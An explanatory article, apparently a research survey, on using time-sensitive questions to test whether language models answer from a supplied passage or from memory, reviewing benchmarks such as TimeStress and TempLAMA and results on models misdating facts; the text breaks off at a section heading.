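# Questions about time as a test of whether language models follow their context or their memory

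## Two sources for one answer, and why dates help to tell them apart

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, and a great many facts can then be recovered from them. For example, given only "The capital of France is", a model will continue with "Paris". Researchers call this store of facts parametric memory, because the weights are the model's parameters. Here, "memory" means whatever a model can produce from its trained weights alone. A model can also draw its answer from the context, which is text that someone supplies in the prompt along with the question, such as a news article or an encyclopedia entry.

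To measure memory alone, an experimenter asks the question and supplies nothing else. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020) named this set-up "closed-book question answering". Unless it is a lucky guess, a correct closed-book answer must have come from the model's weights.

Many systems in use search for documents before they answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the standard method, now usually called RAG. The system searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt before the model answers. Part of the appeal is that an operator can replace the collection when the world changes without changing the model.

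A model's weights stay as they were at the end of training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a recent example. Argentina were football's world champions from 2022 until the 2026 final, which Spain won. A model trained before that final has "Argentina" in memory, but a prompt that opens with the result supports "Spain". This is a knowledge conflict, in which two sources support different answers. A conflict can also occur between two passages in the same prompt, or within the model's memory, in which case the model gives different answers when the same question is worded differently.

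Nobody can see directly which source a model used, so experimenters make the two sources disagree and check which answer the model gives. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started from questions that a model already answered correctly, replaced the answer everywhere in the accompanying passage, and asked again. In their example, the question is whom the US fought in World War I, and the altered passage says that the US declared war on Taiwan. The original answer, "Germany", suggests that the model used its memory, while the substitute, "Taiwan", suggests that it used the passage. All other answers go into a third category. Their memorization ratio is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers. If 100 questions yield 30 originals, 45 substitutes and 25 others, the ratio is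 30/75, or 0.4. Leaving out the 25 others matters because, in their experiments, conflicts pushed a large share of answers into that category.

A model may follow a passage only because it has no competing answer in memory. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on six kinds of fact. When a passage named the wrong author of a book, the smaller models almost never gave the right one. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name a single author even without the false statement, so their answers don't show that they favored the context over their memory. A test should therefore ask each question without a passage first, to check that the model knows the answer.

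### Facts with dates

Databases commonly store a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United Kingdom, prime minister, John Major). That fact was true only for a while, so the record also needs a time. A single year is enough for some purposes. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example (Germany, currency, euro, 2012). The validity period, the whole span during which a fact holds, is more useful for testing models. For Major as prime minister, it runs from 28 November 1990 to 2 May 1997.

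*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) defines this exactly. A fact is valid over a period [a, b], and the question asks about a time τ. The time is correct for the fact if all of τ lies within [a, b], incorrect if none of it does, and transitional if only part of it does. For Major as prime minister, 1995 is correct, 1985 is incorrect, and 1997 is transitional because either Major or Tony Blair could be the right answer. An experimenter who wants one right answer per question should avoid transitional years.

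A time-sensitive question is one whose correct answer changes when its date changes. This definition follows *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2021), which also requires that answering take some reasoning about time. A question that contains a date may therefore not qualify. The paper's example asks for the title of the last Harry Potter novel in 2007, where the date is unnecessary because "last" already fixes the year. *HoH* (2025) uses a wider definition that includes questions with no date, such as who is president now, if the answer depends on the day they are asked.

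A question can give its date explicitly or implicitly. A reader can place an explicit temporal expression, such as "in 1995", on a calendar without knowing anything else. *It's High Time*, a survey of the field by Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), illustrates the implicit kind with a question about who was prime minister of the UK when the Berlin Wall fell. The reader must first work out that the Wall fell in November 1989, and only then look for the prime minister (Margaret Thatcher). Explicit expressions are easier to use for telling sources apart, because a wrong answer cannot come from misdating the event.

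### One question, five prompts

Take the question "Who was UK prime minister in 1995?" and vary only what comes with it.

| Passage in the prompt | What "John Major" would show | What another answer would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Memory holds the fact | Memory lacks the fact or has it under the wrong years |
| Major was prime minister from November 1990 to May 1997 | Nothing about the source, if the model also knows the answer closed-book | The model failed to use a good passage |
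| A paragraph about coral reefs | The model fell back on memory | Interference from the passage, if the closed-book answer was right |
| Major was prime minister from November 1960 to May 1967 | Memory, or copying of the name without regard to the dates | "The passage does not cover 1995" would show attention to the dates |
| Tony Blair was prime minister in 1995 | Memory won | "Tony Blair" points to the passage, if the closed-book answer was Major |

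Most question-answering tests give the model a relevant passage. If the model already knows the answer, we can't tell whether a correct response came from the passage or from memory. We can attribute a correct response to the passage only if the model answered wrongly without it, because then the passage must have made the difference.

Changing the dates in a passage often creates no conflict between the two sources, because both still offer the same name. A model that ignores the passage will answer "John Major", and so will a model that picks out the only politician in the passage and ignores 1960 or 1967. *Context Matters* (Schumacher, Haji and colleagues, 2024) replaced each year in its passages with a random one between 1850 and 2024 and kept the original name as the expected answer. GPT-3.5, before any extra training, gave the expected answer to 29.2 percent of the questions with no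 passage and to 74.5 percent with a redated one. Memory alone cannot explain that increase, so on many questions the model must have taken the name from a passage whose dates no longer fit, and the scoring counted this as success.

A passage that names another person makes the source of the answer much clearer. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) relies on the same logic, concluding that the model used the passage if it answers with the planted "Milan". The choice of name still matters because Blair became prime minister two years later, so a model that misremembers the dates might answer "Tony Blair" without any passage. Neil Kinnock would be a safer choice, since he led the opposition but never became prime minister. The closed-book answer reveals this kind of error whichever name is planted.

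Changing dates can also separate the sources if the passage names more than one candidate. Suppose it lists Thatcher from May 1979 to November 1990, then Major to May 1997, then Blair to June 2007, and the experimenter adds the same number of years to every date. With a shift of four years or less, Major's term still covers all of 1995. A five-year shift moves the handover from Thatcher to Major to November 1995, so the year is split between them. A six-year shift puts Thatcher in office for all of 1995, and a model that follows the list should answer "Margaret Thatcher". Moving the dates back three years makes the answer Blair. A model that relies on memory should still answer Major, so the name now shows which source the model used, and the experimenter knows exactly how large an error in the dates was needed to change the answer.

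### The case for dates as a test

Much of the appeal of time questions is that a wrong answer for one year can be the right answer for another. Substitution tests with undated facts tend to need a falsehood, such as London as the capital of Poland, which a model might reject because it is absurd. With dated facts, the same subject and relation can have different objects in different years, so a test can take its wrong answers for 1995 from other years. *Set the Clock* (2024) counts the distinct correct answers that a question has had over a period, and keeps only questions with at least five between 2000 and 2023. The question of who is UK prime minister qualifies, with seven.

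Dates also form a scale. A date that is thirty years off is more wrong than one that is three years off, whereas Taiwan is not obviously a larger error than Brazil as America's enemy in 1917. An experimenter can therefore test how wrong a passage has to be before a model stops following it, which a simple swap of names does not allow.

Dates also suit this test because models seem to remember them only partly. If models knew every date or none, either the context or their memory would have little to contribute. Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested 18 open models from around 2024. The best one got every comparison between right and wrong dates correct for only 6 percent of the facts, although the better models usually preferred the right date in any single comparison. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) describes a related fault in newer systems, which retrieve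 a correct fact over several turns of conversation but attach it to the wrong time, often drifting back to the present day. A model that partly remembers who governed in 1995 can learn from a passage on the subject, but it may also know enough to resist a wrong one.

Schumacher and colleagues conclude that temporal question answering "provides a unique testbed" for robustness to context. This is a premise that their experiments cannot establish, because both of their question sets are about time and they have no undated set for comparison. Not all of their questions are strictly time-sensitive, either. One is which college Tom Heinsohn led to a National Invitation Tournament title in 1954 (Holy Cross). If the year were changed, the question would stop making sense rather than have a different answer, so it tests context use much as a question about a country's capital does.

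Undated questions can also separate context from memory, as the work of Longpre and of Fouilhé shows, so calling dated questions "unique" in this respect is probably too strong. The weaker claim that changeable facts behave differently has some support. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) found that adding context improved answers to questions whose answers change and often harmed answers to stable ones. But this is a difference in how well models answered, and it does not settle whether dated questions are better at telling the two sources apart.

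### What a model ought to do

A test also needs a standard of good behaviour. The usual reference is Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*. They list seven requirements, which Schumacher and colleagues condense to five:

1. Answer correctly when the passage is a good one.
2. Answer correctly despite noise or irrelevant text, if memory holds the answer.
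3. Change the answer when the passage conflicts with memory.
4. Answer correctly from memory when there is no passage, or only an irrelevant one.
5. Reply "unanswerable" when memory does not hold the answer and no passage supplies it.

The shorter list covers irrelevant text twice and loses a distinction. In the original, noise is text added to a passage that still contains the answer. Shaier and colleagues also ask for consistency when a model does not know the answer. An irrelevant passage should not change the reply the model would give without it, even if that reply is wrong.

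Average scores make this consistency requirement easy to overlook. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant text still flips individual answers of recent models, with examples from GPT-5.4. Overall accuracy barely changes because some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. To know whether the text about coral reefs had any effect, an experimenter has to compare the answers question by question.

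Only the third requirement is contentious. Shaier and colleagues argue that relevant context should always take priority over memory, because the world changes and memory becomes outdated. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) proposed the same order earlier, in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*: relevant context, then memory, then irrelevant context. They count a passage as relevant if it logically entails an answer to the question, even if that answer is false.

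This rule gives odd results on the five prompts. The passage that puts Blair in office in 1995 entails an answer, so the ideal answer is "Tony Blair". The passage that gives Major's term as 1960 to 1967 entails nothing about 1995, so it counts as irrelevant even though it names the right man, and the ideal model answers "John Major" from memory. The list of three prime ministers with dates shifted by six years does entail an answer, so it is relevant, and the ideal answer is "Margaret Thatcher".

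Schumacher and colleagues start from a different ideal. They write that a robust model should answer correctly if it knows the answer, even when the context is incorrect. For the Blair passage that means "John Major", so the correct response under one standard is wrong under the other, and the same paper cites both. A model whose training ended before a match may be unable to tell a true report that Spain has beaten Argentina from a false report that some other team has. To follow the first and resist the second, it needs information about where the text came from or how likely it is to be true, and the passage alone may provide neither. Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest, as future work, ranking some sources above the model's memory and others below it. Fouilhé and colleagues likewise want the model to follow the context in most cases, but not in prompt injections, where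 someone plants text to manipulate the model.

Some evidence suggests that the two aims also compete in practice. Shaier and colleagues found that systems more easily misled by noise were often better at following a conflicting passage. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, distracting words cut the accuracy of a small model called DistilBERT from 97.4 to 4.0 percent on questions it knew, yet it followed the conflicting passage 73.0 percent of the time, close to the best score. Longformer was still 71.4 percent accurate with the distracting words, but it followed the conflicting passage less often, 66.3 percent of the time. Shaier and colleagues suggest that a system that attends to everything in its context may pick up both the noise and the new answer. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't fit their figures for MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, where ALBERT did worst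 on both measures and RoBERTa did well on both. The study covered only six small models, so it is weak evidence for a general trade-off.

The standards conflict regardless of that trade-off, and the choice between them changes how a result should be interpreted. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2 percent to 33.7 percent when it was given a plausible conflicting passage. That is a poor result when answers are judged against the truth, but following the passage would have counted in the model's favour if the task had been to answer from it.

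## Whether models attach facts to the right years

A dated fact consists of a name and the years in which that name is the right answer, and a model can learn one without the other. If a model has learned that John Major was prime minister but not when, a misdated passage will conflict with little in its memory. To test what a model remembers, researchers ask it closed-book questions, which come with no passage, and change only the date or the wording.

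In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly answered "Nawaz Sharif", but it gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. Pakistan had no prime minister in 1970, Benazir Bhutto was in office in 1995, and Yousaf Raza Gilani was in office in 2010. The correct answer for 1992 therefore does not show that the model linked Sharif to that year.

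### Learning from text that carries no date

*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2022) offers an early explanation of such errors. Training usually ignores when a text was written. A model is therefore trained on "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers" as contradictory statements, with nothing to show which came first.

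Dhingra and colleagues expected three problems to follow. In the first, which they called averaging, the model spreads its confidence over the successive teams and has little confidence in any of them. The second is forgetting. More text comes from recent years than from earlier ones, so the model learns facts that held only in the earlier years less well. The third is poor calibration after training ends. A model should stay confident about the capital of Alaska and become less confident about its governor, but undated text does little to teach it the difference.

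TempLAMA tests whether models attach facts to the right years, using 50,310 fill-in-the-blank sentences covering 2010 to 2020. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and involve nine relations whose answers change over time, such as "plays for" and "is the head of the government of". Each sentence comes with a year, so the correct answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019.

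The researchers then gave T5, a Google model with about 770 million parameters, further training on a million news articles from each year between 2010 and 2018. They trained one version on the unlabelled articles, another on the same articles with a short label such as "year: 2014" in front of each text, and nine separate models on one year each. They scored the answers with F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale up to 100. On TempLAMA questions from 2010 to 2018, the unlabelled version scored 28.1, the nine yearly models 28.5 and the labelled version 29.6. The label helped more in a version with 11 billion parameters, raising its score on questions from 2010 to 2020 from 28.4 to 30.5, but didn't help at all in the smallest version.

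The label helped a little. For the head of the UK government in 2011, the undated model gave Theresa May and the labelled one David Cameron. For May's own position in 2014, the undated model gave prime minister and the labelled one, correctly, home secretary. Dhingra and colleagues interpret this as averaging, because the undated model tended to name whoever was most in the news over the whole period. But the undated model apparently got no year at test time either, so it couldn't tell 2011 from 2017. Its errors show which name it produces when no year is specified, but not that it had lost Cameron's dates. Even without the year, it scored within 1.5 points of the labelled model.

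Sorting the facts by how long they stayed true gives better evidence for averaging. The undated model did well on answers that held for many years, while the single-year models did better on answers that held for less than five. The single-year models also showed forgetting. They got worse the further a question was from their own year, and they worsened faster for later years than for earlier ones.

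To test calibration, the researchers wrote 86 sentences about the future, some about things that never move, such as Seattle's Space Needle, and some about things that move every year, such as the NBA All-Star Game. The labelled model became less certain about the things that move as the years went on, while its certainty about the fixed things stayed about the same for the first few years. This is the right pattern, but 86 handwritten sentences are limited evidence for it.

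Only about 4 percent of the sentences in the news articles mention a year from the period. The label gives the other 96 percent an approximate date, which is probably why it works. The date is approximate because an article from 2017 may describe something that happened in 1990.

### Keeping the answer and changing the date

Ammar Khodja and colleagues test the dates more directly than TempLAMA does. Their dataset, TimeStress, contains 2,003 well-known facts, each true for a single period of more than three years that ended before 2021. GPT-4o turned every fact into a question followed by its answer, and the researchers put a date in front: "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama". Then they swap in a date when the answer was wrong, such as 1998, and compare how probable the model finds "Barack Obama" in the two cases. The model wins the comparison if

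P(o | s, r, τ⁺) > P(o | s, r, τ⁻)

where s, r and o are the subject, relation and object, τ⁺ is a correct date and τ⁻ an incorrect one. The win rate for a fact is the share of comparisons that the model wins. A model counts as robust on a fact only if it wins all of them.

Suppose a model gives "Barack Obama" a probability of 0.90 for 2011 and 0.80 for 2014, both correct years. It gives 0.10 for 1998, 0.30 for 2005 and 0.85 for 2019, all incorrect years. Pairing each correct year with each incorrect year gives six comparisons. The correct year has the higher probability in every pair except 2014 and 2019, so the win rate is 5/6, or 83 percent, and the model is not robust on this fact. The years 2009 and 2017 are excluded because they are transitional.

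The researchers vary the dates by distance and precision. Incorrect dates can be up to five times the length of the validity period away from its midpoint, so for Obama they can go back to about 1973. Each date can be a year, a month and year, or an exact day.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested 18 models with between 450 million and 70 billion parameters. The five best won between 78 and 87 percent of their comparisons, but even the most robust model, the instruction-tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, won every comparison for only about 17 percent of the facts when the dates were plain years. With months and days included, the published figure is 11 percent (6 percent in an earlier draft). Most of the other models scored 3 percent or less.

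An average fact comes with 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, so a model has to win every one of hundreds of comparisons. If it won each one independently with a probability of 99 percent, it would still win 300 in a row only about 5 percent of the time. The comparisons aren't really independent, because they share dates, but requiring a model to win all of them will still give fairly good models low scores.

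The 11 percent isn't an accuracy figure either, because the comparison shows only whether the date moves the probability in the right direction, not whether the right name is the most probable. In the worked case, the model fails on the fact even though it would almost certainly answer "Obama" for 2014. A model can also pass and still give wrong answers. If it gives "Obama" a probability of 0.30 for 2005 and every other name less, it will answer "Obama" for that year.

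Errors on distant dates are harder to excuse than errors near the start or end of a fact's validity period, because people who roughly know when a fact was true don't make them. Ammar Khodja and colleagues looked at facts for which a model got at least 95 percent of comparisons right, but not all. Of the errors on these facts, 19 percent involved dates at least one full length of the validity period away from its midpoint, and 6 percent involved dates at least three lengths away, which is 24 years for an eight-year presidency. Some questions in the set use absurd dates, such as one about Pierce Brosnan's wife in 1954, when he was a year old.

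Models were also inconsistent when the precision of the date changed. Among the five most robust models, a model that got every comparison right at one level of precision failed 28 percent of the time at another. On the release page for its *TimeStress* dataset, the French telecoms company Orange describes a model that recognizes a fact for "2020" but not for "March 2020". Much of this inconsistency seems to come from uncertainty about exactly when a fact began or ended, because it shrank for dates further from those points, though it never quite disappeared.

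The models did better when there were more alternatives, which fits badly with averaging. If successive facts blur together, a role that many people have held should be harder to date than one with a single holder. Ammar Khodja and colleagues have no explanation for this. Offices with many holders, such as head of state, may also be the ones that people write about with dates attached.

### Eight ways to test the date

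Wallat and colleagues ran eight tests on six models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (27 billion), Qwen 2.5 (32 billion), Jamba 1.5 (52 billion), Command R+ (104 billion) and the November 2023 version of GPT-4. All six are now several generations old. Four of the tests used 3,000 questions based on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. Each question ended in a year, and the researchers changed only the date. In most of the tests, another language model judged whether the answers were right.

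| Test | What changes | Result across the six models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative date | "in 2019" becomes "5 years ago" | 28–50% of correct answers lost |
| No date | "in 2019" disappears | 40–49% of correct answers lost |
| Wrong year | The year is off by 1, 5 or 10 | Score falls by 44–70% at ten years |
| Reverse question | "Who was president in 2005?" becomes "When was Bush president?" | 47–68% of correct answers lost |
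| Date first | "In 2019" moves to the front | Score rises by 1–5% |
| Claim checking | The model judges a dated claim | 31–53% judged correctly |
| Dating an event | The model gives the year or the exact day | Right year 53–77%, right day 13–56% |
| Ordering events | The model says whether one event came before another | Between chance and 87% for most models |

The losses are relative to each model's accuracy on the original questions. Llama 3.1 answered 26.3 percent of the original questions correctly and 13.2 percent when they used relative dates, a loss of about half.

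**Relative dates.** This loss may occur because a model misjudges the current year, even if it has stored the fact under the right year. Unlike the original question, one that says "5 years ago" requires a fixed idea of what year it is now. Wallat and colleagues asked each model for the current year, worked out "5 years ago" from its reply, and checked that the models could do the subtraction. Even so, a model might reply "2023" to that question and behave as if it were 2021 when it answers the next one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* raises this possibility. In one of that 2026 paper's tests, six models assigned higher probability to past-tense wording even for future events, such as the 2026 Winter Olympics. This could mean that the models have a poor sense of the present, or only that most writing about events is in the past tense.

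When the date was removed, the models still got between 51 and 60 percent of the questions they had answered correctly with it right. This is the most important result for anyone who uses dated questions as a test, because it shows that a right answer need not depend on the year. It doesn't prove that the models ignored the year when they had it. Some questions may not have needed their year, as with the last Harry Potter novel. Another example is the question of what Ankara's official aid bill was for in 1997 (the answer is Cyprus).

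The lost answers are just as ambiguous. Without a date, "Who was prime minister of Pakistan?" has many right answers, but the scoring accepts only one. A model that names Benazir Bhutto has not made a mistake, though the best response would be to list the holders or ask which year the user means. A question about a unique event still has one right answer without the date, but it offers fewer clues to that answer. Wallat and colleagues describe both cases and expect fewer correct answers in both, but the figures don't separate them.

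The **wrong-year** test puts a false year in the question but keeps the same expected answer, so a drop in correct answers is not clearly bad. A model that attends to the year should answer differently or object that no such event happened that year. All six models gave fewer correct answers when the year was off by one than when the previous test removed it, so they were not ignoring the year. GPT-4 started at 43.1 percent and scored 23.0 percent with no year and 13.3 percent with the wrong one.

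However, five of the six models have identical scores, to the decimal, for a one-year and a ten-year error, which is hard to believe. The scores for a five-year error are higher than both. Wallat and colleagues suggest that recurring events, such as elections every four years, explain this, but a five-year shift does not match a four-year cycle. The safest conclusion is that a wrong year changes many answers, but we can't tell from these figures whether a larger error changes more of them.

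GPT-4 correctly answered 31.4 percent of the forward questions, which ask for a name, but only 16.5 percent in both directions, where it also had to give the period, such as 2001 to 2009. Wallat and colleagues conclude that many correct answers do not rest on a sound grasp of when the fact held. That is plausible, but the reverse question is also harder, because a model can know that Bush was president in 2005 without knowing when his presidency began and ended. Models also have trouble reversing facts that have no date in them, so not all of the drop comes from trouble with time.

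Llama 3.1 gave the right year for 52.8 percent of major events since 1750 and the right day for 13.0 percent. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77.0 percent and the right day for 56.3 percent. Llama tended to date events too late. Most of its errors were small, but one date was off by more than 300 years.

A model that can date two events should be able to order them. If Llama knew the year of 52.8 percent of events, it would know both years for about 28 percent of pairs, and guessing on the rest would bring its score to roughly 64 percent. It scored 49.8 percent on pairs a century apart, which is about chance. GPT-4 did use its knowledge to some extent, since its score rose from 53.5 percent for events in the same year to 86.6 percent for events a hundred years apart. Three of the other models have identical scores at gaps of one, ten and a hundred years, so their results on this test are as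 suspect as those for the wrong years.

Claim checking provides the least evidence about whether models attach facts to the right years, because many models declined to judge for lack of information and the results depend heavily on the scoring method. Qwen 2.5 scored 74.7 percent when a program searched its output for the right label, but 31.4 percent when another model graded it.

Wallat and colleagues removed the dates from 1,000 new questions and put them back in stages. GPT-4 scored 27.8 percent with no date, 32.3 with a relative date, 42.2 with a plain year and 43.5 with the year at the start of the question. This is the clearest sign that the year matters to the models on average, since nothing else in the question changed. They also found that answers which stayed the same across rewordings were more likely to be correct, which gives users a way to spot doubtful answers without knowing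 the right one. In their example, one model placed the footballer Bernardo Corradi at Fiorentina in 2006, but when asked when he had played for Fiorentina, it replied that he never did.

### Right names with wrong dates, and the reverse

A model can give the right name with the wrong date, and ordinary scoring, which checks only the answer, will miss the error. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) check the dates in a model's explanation as well as its answer. They generate their questions from a database, so one query returns both the correct answer and the correct dates. For example, a question may ask which Brazilian president's term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The model has to name Michel Temer and give 1 January 2019 as the end of his term. On average, models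 gave the right answer with a wrong date 21.7 percent of the time. The models tested were GPT-4o and others from the same period or earlier.

Wrong answers also differ in what they reveal about memory. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) compare each wrong answer with the full list of people or companies that have ever held the position. When asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama 2 answered "Toshiba", a former owner. Sharp owned the company by then, so the model had attached a true fact to the wrong year. When asked who coached the football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it gave a name that appears nowhere in the club's record. Exact match would score both answers as zero, but only the Toshiba answer is a dating error. The paper tests six older models, whose training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024.

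*Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (Wallat, Jatowt and Anand, 2024) gives examples of several kinds of dating error in older systems. ChatGPT named *Forrest Gump* as the winner of seven Oscars in 1994. The correct answer was *Schindler's List*; *Forrest Gump* won its Oscars a year later. Alpaca, a small model from 2023, answered a question about a boxing title lost in 1995 with Mike Tyson, apparently ignoring the year. It also said Tom Brady played for the New England Patriots in 2020, after he had left for Tampa Bay. A model that gives an outdated answer like this may still have the newer fact in memory. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) cites an experiment in which models often gave the old answer in their own words but picked the current one from a list.

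### What has changed in newer models

TimeStress and the eight tests covered models from 2023 and 2024, and at least one of the weaknesses they found no longer appears in a stronger model. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked a model for the year of each event, kept only the events it dated correctly, and then asked it to put them in order. GPT-4.1 ordered two events correctly every time. It got the whole list right in 45 percent of trials with five events, 10 percent with ten, and none with twenty.

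Here too, counting only perfect lists as correct exaggerates the failure. Even with twenty events, about 94 percent of all pairs in GPT-4.1's lists were in the right order. Still, the model had just given the correct year for every event, so sorting them should have been trivial.

GPT-5 made no ordering errors on lists of any length at medium or high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much intermediate text the model produces before it answers. At low effort it failed on longer lists, much as earlier models had. This suggests that the earlier models often made ordering errors because they failed to use dates they already knew. It does not show that GPT-5 attaches more facts to the right years than they did, because the researchers removed every event whose year the model didn't know.

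Until recently, it was unclear how the year in a question leads a model to one name rather than another. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied this in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the newest from December 2025. They put TempLAMA facts in sentences that start with the year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". These models process text in a series of layers, and in each layer a word can take in information from earlier words. The researchers blocked that flow at chosen points and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

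Researchers found that information about the year travels through the model by two routes. In the early and middle layers, it is added to the representation of the subject's name, so that the model's internal representation of "Cristiano Ronaldo" becomes specific to 2010. From the middle layers on, it also passes directly to the last word of the sentence. The model uses both routes for most questions.

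To check the first route, Niwa and colleagues copied the representation of the subject from a sentence about one year into the same sentence about another. The answer for the first year became more probable and the answer for the second less so, while the probabilities of answers for other years hardly changed. A general "2010" signal, estimated from other subjects, produced at most about a quarter of this effect. The copied representation therefore carried mostly information about that subject in that year.

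This may also explain why moving the date to the front helped in the eight tests. These models process text from left to right, so their representation of the word "president" can include information from "2019" only if the year comes first. Wallat and colleagues had guessed that this was the reason. If the date comes last, it can't affect the answer through the subject but can still affect it directly, which would fit a gain of only 1 to 5 percent. Niwa and colleagues did not test sentences with the date at the end, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

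Their experiment shows that the year can determine the answer, and that a correct response is not always a popular name that happens to fit. But they kept only facts for which a model already gave different correct answers for different years. That filter would have excluded Mistral-7B's answers about Pakistan, which named Nawaz Sharif for every year, so the study cannot measure how common such cases are.

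## When a model knows the new fact but gives the old one

A model that names a former president when asked for the current one may never have learned who came next, or it may have learned both names and still give the older one. If it never learned the newer name, developers have to supply it through retrieval or further training, but if it did, asking a better question may be enough.

Language models often give outdated answers. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* reports a test with 54 prompts about 18 recurring facts, such as which city most recently hosted the Summer Olympics. Models without chat training gave the current answer on 4 percent of the prompts and an outdated one on 81 percent. These results don't show whether the models had learned the current answer. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*.

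They use the term parametric temporal conflict for cases in which the newer fact is in memory but loses to the older one. Write q for a plain question, c for a cue that adds a date, and "old" and "new" for two successive answers. A model has the conflict if both of these hold:

P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

In this conflict, the old answer is more probable when the question has no date, and the new one is much more probable when the question gives a date on which it was true. For example, François Hollande succeeded Nicolas Sarkozy as president of France in May 2012. The undated question is "Who is the head of state of France?", and a dated one would be "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?" A model shows the conflict if Sarkozy is the more probable answer to the first question and Hollande to the second. When Hossain and colleagues count cases, they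 require only that the new answer be more probable on the dated question, not much more probable.

"New" means the later of two successive holders, who need not be the current one. Hollande left office in 2017, so neither he nor Sarkozy is a correct answer to the plain question today. A model that favors Sarkozy over Hollande is therefore not necessarily choosing an outdated answer over a current one.

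### The benchmark and its filter

The test uses 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, all between 2010 and 2024. They include 183 changes of head of state, 208 of chief executive, and far more of head of government, chairperson and head coach. For every record, a program checked that the old holder had served at least 180 days, that the new one started within 60 days of the old one's departure, and that the two were different people with English names in the database. These checks catch inconsistent records but not errors in Wikidata itself. Hossain and colleagues planned a human check of 200 records but had not finished it when they published.

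A model that has never learned about Hollande cannot have a conflict about him, so the researchers keep a record for a given model only if the new name is probable enough when the model is given the dated question. The name's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) must be at least −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5 percent per token.

This filter is lenient because likely later tokens can make up for an unlikely first one. A four-token name passes if its first token has a probability of 0.001 and the other three have 0.9 each, even though the model would almost never write that name on its own.

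Hossain and colleagues tested four open-weight base models, which are trained to continue text but have had no further training to answer questions. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all 8,746 records, and the last is a share of those that pass the filter.

| Model | Old name ahead, plain question | New name ahead, dated question | Records that pass the filter | Conflicts among those that pass |
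| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 53.0% | 47.5% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 54.4% | 47.6% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral v0.3 (7 billion) | 54.0% | 49.7% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 54.0% | 50.5% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

The old name is ahead on more than half of all records, but few of these meet the full definition. The rate depends on the filter, and rises to between 6.9 and 13.9 percent with a stricter threshold of −2.

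### Preference or weak knowledge

A model with no knowledge of the answer would put the old name ahead of the new one about half the time, so a figure of 53 or 54 percent is poor evidence that models favor old facts. The dated questions name a time when the new holder was in office, yet the new name is ahead on only 47.5 to 50.5 percent of records, which is no better than chance. Weak knowledge seems to be the main problem across the whole benchmark. Many of the subjects are obscure, and some share a name, such as the places called Fântânele.

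Some of the records that meet the definition could also be noise, because almost any change of wording will change some answers where the model only slightly favours one name. The published rates imply that adding the date switched 1.6 to 2.8 percent of all records the wrong way, from the new name to the old one. In the smallest model, 1.9 percent switched that way and 2.4 percent switched from old to new, so most of its apparent conflicts could be noise of this kind. In Llama the figures are 2.8 and 7.3 percent, a gap that is much harder to explain by wording alone.

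Heads of state provide the best evidence that some conflicts are real. Depending on the model, 6.6 to 23.5 percent of their records show a conflict, two to three times the rate for the next kind of office. Training data probably contains far more text about presidents than about most chairpersons, so if missing knowledge were the cause, heads of state should show fewer conflicts. However, this group has only 183 records.

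Hossain and colleagues suspect that models give older facts because those facts have had more time to build up in the training text. They did not test this directly, which would require counting how often each fact appeared or following one model through its training. They also suggest that how recent a model's training text is may matter more than which family the model belongs to, since Mistral and Llama share 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models share only 38 despite having the same training data.

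But Mistral and Llama also have many more conflicts. If each model's conflicts fell on records at random, Mistral and Llama would share about 38 and the other pair about 8. Both pairs share about five times that number, so the comparison provides little evidence about recency.

### What a date recovers

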